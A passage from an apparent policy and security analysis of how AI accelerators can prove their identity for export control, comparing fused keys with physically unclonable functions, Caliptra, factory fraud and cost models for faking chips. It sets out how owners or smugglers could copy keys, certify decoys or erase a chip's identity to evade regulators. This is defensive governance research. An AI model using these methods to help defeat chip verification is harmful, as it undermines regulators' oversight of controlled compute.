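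Menhorn recommends using the PUF key as little as possible, since an attacker can learn about it from the chip's power consumption. The PUF key also does not meet FIPS, the US federal standards for cryptography, if the customer uses it directly to encrypt data stored outside the chip's security boundary. Menhorn proposes creating a separate key that meets the standards and encrypting it with the PUF key.

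Encrypting a stored identity key with a PUF-derived key has a practical advantage over deriving the identity key directly from the PUF. If the PUF drifts, the chip can decrypt its identity key, enrol the PUF again and encrypt the same key with the new PUF key, so the public key and certificate do not change. However, unless the chip generated the identity key itself, someone could have kept a copy.

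All these products protect the customer's secrets from other people. In export control, the customer is the potential attacker, so a product's commercial success is weak evidence that it would work there.

The closest example for data-centre chips is Caliptra, an open design for the security circuit that starts a chip and proves its identity. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have contributed to it, but Nvidia's GPUs do not necessarily use it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, each chip stores an encrypted secret in its fuses. At every cold start, the hardware decrypts the secret, derives the device identity key and clears the decrypted secret.

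The key that decrypts this secret may be the same in every chip of a design, or it may come from a PUF. CHIPS Alliance prefers the PUF. If all the chips share a key, an attacker who finds it in one chip can decrypt the fuse contents of any other, whereas with a PUF the attacker has to extract a new key for each chip. But Caliptra's threat model, like Nvidia's for the H100, excludes attacks that open the package.

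### Who could keep a copy of the key

PUFs also have an advantage in the factory because nobody has to load a secret into the chip. Moyer's *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs* gives the example of a company that loads a unique number into each chip without paying for a secure factory. When the chips start reporting over the internet, several have the same number, and the company cannot tell which one is genuine. Synopsys advertises SRAM PUFs as secure "even in a non-trustworthy supply chain".

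For cheap chips, the savings may determine the choice between PUF-derived and stored keys. Erik Wood of Infineon, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, considered using a subcontractor's secure rooms for the final programming and testing of microcontrollers, which would have raised the price of a $2 chip to $5. The same $3 would add only 0.01 per cent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

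A stored key can also be unknown to the factory if the chip generates it. Caliptra allows the secret in the fuses to come from the chip's random number generator, an outside machine, or a combination of the two. Fuses therefore don't require the method Nvidia chose for the H100, in which the private key briefly exists outside the chip.

A PUF can still help when the factory supplies the fuse contents. If Caliptra decrypts those contents with a PUF key that the factory does not know, the factory cannot calculate the resulting secret. If Caliptra instead uses a key common to all chips, anyone who knows that key and the fuse contents can calculate the secret.

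Someone has to certify the matching public key whether the private key is derived from a PUF or stored. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a tester collects from each new chip a certificate request containing its public key. A secure machine on an isolated network checks an authentication code on the request before signing the certificate. Without this check, an intruder on the factory network could submit their own public key and obtain a genuine certificate for a decoy.

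A dishonest maker has more options than an intruder:

| Fraud | Key loaded into fuses from outside | Key generated on the chip, then fused | PUF-derived key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy of the key | Easy | Requires a hidden way to read the key, or a predictable random number generator | Requires a hidden way to read the response, or a fake PUF |
| Give several chips the same key | Easy | Requires a rigged random number generator | Requires a fake PUF |
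| Certify a key that belongs to no chip | Easy | Easy | Easy |

A PUF cannot prevent someone from certifying a key that belongs to no chip, which requires no change to the hardware. Once issued, the certificate would let an ordinary computer pass as an accelerator. A regulator could at least detect large-scale fraud by comparing the number of certificates with the number of working chips from the foundry.

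Caliptra also lets a buyer who distrusts the supply chain add a new secret after delivery. It reserves 32 bytes of fuses for random values and derives a second identity key from those values and the factory secret. Someone who copied only the factory secret cannot calculate the new key. CHIPS Alliance intends this feature for buyers, but an inspector could also use it. During a visit, the inspector could have the chip add fresh random values, confirm that the new key comes from the chip in the room, and tell the regulator to accept only that key from then on, so that copies of the factory key no longer work. The owner could still extract the new key later, and the fuses have room for only a few such changes.

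Control over PUF enrolment matters just as much. Intel's *Intrinsic ID PUF Enrollment* explains that on Intel's FPGAs, the customer starts enrolment with Intel's programming software. This suits a customer who wants to protect a design, but the maker of an export-controlled chip would have to enrol the PUF before sale and then permanently disable enrolment.

AMD's chips seem to have fuses for this purpose. The programming menu in *Secure Boot on Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* lists SYN_WR_LOCK, which probably locks the helper data, and REG_DIS, which probably disables enrolment. It also lists SYN_INVLD, which appears to invalidate the helper data. An owner with access to SYN_INVLD could permanently remove a chip's identity and claim that it had failed.

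### Keeping the same identity for years

Fuses rarely lose their values, so a stored key usually lasts as long as the chip. A PUF may stop producing the correct key in an accelerator that otherwise works. Suppose 1,000 of a million accelerators fail this way each year, and another 500 stop authenticating because smugglers diverted them. Two thirds of the 1,500 chips that stop authenticating would still belong to honest owners.

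But accelerators also break for other reasons. If 2 per cent of them failed each year, a regulator would have to deal with 20,000 chips that had stopped responding, and PUF failures would add only 5 per cent to that number. The regulator needs a procedure for broken chips whichever kind of key they use, such as requiring owners to hand them in or show them to an inspector.

Vendors promise reliable PUF-derived keys. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC PUF Helper Data* (2022) states that the helper data recreates the PUF key over the full guaranteed range of temperature and voltage for the life of the part. On the newer Versal chips, AMD supports the PUF only at a nominal supply voltage of 0.70 volts, according to *Black Key* (2021). An owner could cause failures by running the chip outside its permitted temperature or voltage range, so a failed check alone does not show that the fault was accidental.

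A PUF also stops working if the chip loses its helper data. AMD's chips can store this data in fuses, where it is safe from accidental deletion, or with the start-up software. AMD's *Using the PUF* (2025) states that a software package containing the helper data works only on the board that supplied it. A technician who replaced a server's flash memory without copying the data would leave the chip unable to identify itself.

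The maker can prevent this by keeping a copy of the helper data, which is not secret. The 1,785-bit helper data in the earlier example takes 224 bytes, so backups for ten million chips would need only about 2.2 gigabytes.

Such an archive might help investigators identify a smuggled chip whose owner had deleted its helper data. They could try the entries one by one until the chip produced a key that matched a registered public key. At 10 milliseconds per attempt, trying ten million entries would take about 28 hours. This would work only if the chip still accepted helper data from outside. The maker's signature on each entry would stop the owner from submitting altered data the same way.

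Repair requires access to circuits that the security settings normally block. Menhorn warns that programming the Zynq's security fuses prevents Xilinx from testing the chip, so Xilinx may refuse to take it back. Caliptra has a separate state for returned chips, which opens them for debugging and takes them out of normal service. A chip in this state cannot go back to an earlier one. A regulator should cancel the old identity when a chip enters this state and issue a new one only for the replacement.

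Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the identifiers from a discarded GPU could in theory use them to give another GPU "an entirely different life". Caliptra can erase the secrets in its fuses before disposal. But the mismatches in an SRAM PUF remain, and anyone with the chip and an old copy of its helper data could recreate the key, so the maker must also revoke the certificate.

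Revocation works the same way for stored and PUF-derived keys because it applies to the certificate. Replacing a stolen key depends on what the attacker has read. If the attacker has read only the identity key, the chip can derive a new one from the same fuse secret or PUF response with a different label, and the maker can certify it. If the attacker has read the underlying secret or response, they can calculate every key derived from it this way. In a hybrid, a new identity key is also useless if the attacker knows the PUF key that encrypts it and can read the encrypted copy.

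### The cost of faking one chip or thousands

An attack on many chips of the same model has a preparation cost *D* and a cost *c* for reading each chip. If the attack destroys a share *q* of the chips, each worth *v*, the expected cost of attacking *N* chips is

*C* = *D* + *N*(*c* + *qv*)

Suppose preparation costs $1 million, each reading costs $1,000, and the attack destroys one in five chips worth $30,000 each. Attacking one chip has an expected cost of $1,007,000. Attacking 1,000 chips has an expected cost of $8 million, or $8,000 per chip, and produces about 800 usable keys. The preparation cost protects individual chips well but matters much less in large-scale smuggling, where whether the attack is profitable depends on the cost per chip.

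A PUF raises the attacker's cost per chip only if its response is harder to read than fuses or a key while the chip is using it. The PUF's cells are in the same place on every chip of the same design, so the attacker can reuse the preparation, as with a stored key. If a trained model can imitate a challenge-response PUF, the attacker doesn't have to open any chips. If preparation cost $100,000 and collecting the responses and training the model cost $10 per chip, 1,000 fakes would cost $110,000.

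| | Fused key | PUF-derived key | Hybrid | Challenge-response PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to an owner with a laboratory | Uncertain; open to attack with the power on or off | Uncertain; hard to read when off, but error correction adds a leak when on | Similar to a PUF-derived key, unless someone kept a copy of the identity key | Low for most designs, because a model can replace the chip |
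| Cost of faking one chip | High, mostly preparation | High, mostly preparation | High, mostly preparation | Low to moderate |
| Cost of faking thousands | Moderate per chip; each needs its own reading | Moderate per chip; each needs its own reading | Moderate per chip; each needs its own reading | Very low per chip once the attack works |
| Reliability | Very high | Good if drift stays within the limits of error correction | Same as a PUF, but re-enrolment can keep the same identity | Tolerates some errors, but responses drift |
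| Fit with chips already sold | Good; the H100 has one | Poor, unless the chip has suitable memory and the maker can update its firmware | Poor, for the same reason | Very poor; needs a new circuit |
| Ease of independent checking | Anyone can check signatures; testing the fuses requires a laboratory | The same, plus measurements of entropy and errors across many chips | The same as for a PUF, plus a check on where the identity key came from | Difficult; the verifier must keep response data or a model secret |

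A software PUF might work on some chips that have already been sold. wolfSSL's *wolfPUF SRAM-Based Device-Unique Key Generation* describes a program that derives a 256-bit key from SRAM without special PUF hardware. On an accelerator, the program would need memory that the hardware does not clear at start-up, and the maker's firmware would have to read that memory before any other program could.

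Enrolment would be harder than installation, because the chips are already with their owners. A chip enrolling over the network could prove that the new PUF key was its own only by signing it with the old fused key. An owner who had copied the fused key could use it to enrol a decoy. The new key would therefore be no more trustworthy than the old one unless an inspector enrolled each chip in person.

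An open design makes only part of a chip easier to check. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's permanent start-up code and firmware, with test objectives from Microsoft, and confirmed that the developers had fixed all the problems it found. The open design leaves out the fuses, the analogue circuits and the protection against physical attack, which each chip maker adds. An export regulator would need to have those parts tested in each maker's finished chip.

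### What AI-governance researchers recommend

Researchers who study hardware for AI governance put more emphasis on protecting the whole device than on the source of its key. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) state in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that location checks will succeed only if owners cannot read their chips' private keys, and they list how to achieve this as an open question.

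O'Gara and colleagues see promise in a PUF built from the enclosure around the hardware. Sensors measure the enclosure's natural variations, and the device derives a key from the measurements. Opening the enclosure changes these measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key, even if an attacker opens it while the power is off. While the device is running, the same sensors monitor for intrusion and can trigger deletion of the key. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish this from an SRAM PUF, which does not protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

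An enclosure PUF would supply much of what the original argument lacks, because the key would depend on a barrier that the owner has to break. But the enclosure would have to let out several hundred watts of heat and still detect a small hole. It would also complicate repairs, and false alarms could interrupt training. If each accelerator had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day.

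Packaging that only shows signs of tampering would be less useful, because an inspector can examine only the chips that are still there, and the chip whose key is in the decoy may be in another country.

O'Gara and colleagues also favour methods that work on existing accelerators, because major design changes could take several years to reach production. Tee and Happel want to stop relying on stored keys, but their chip fingerprints have not yet passed a security test. For chips in use now, the available option is the fused key together with physical inspections.

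The evidence for choosing between fuses and PUFs in future accelerators is thin. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing tamper protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips, and suggest starting with FPGAs if the chip designers will not cooperate. In August 2026 Karimian still listed standardised testing of complete systems as future research. A fair comparison would require paying independent laboratories to extract both a fused key and a PUF-derived key from the same chip, made in a current process. The laboratories would need to report the cost of extracting the keys from the second and the hundredth chip as well as the first.
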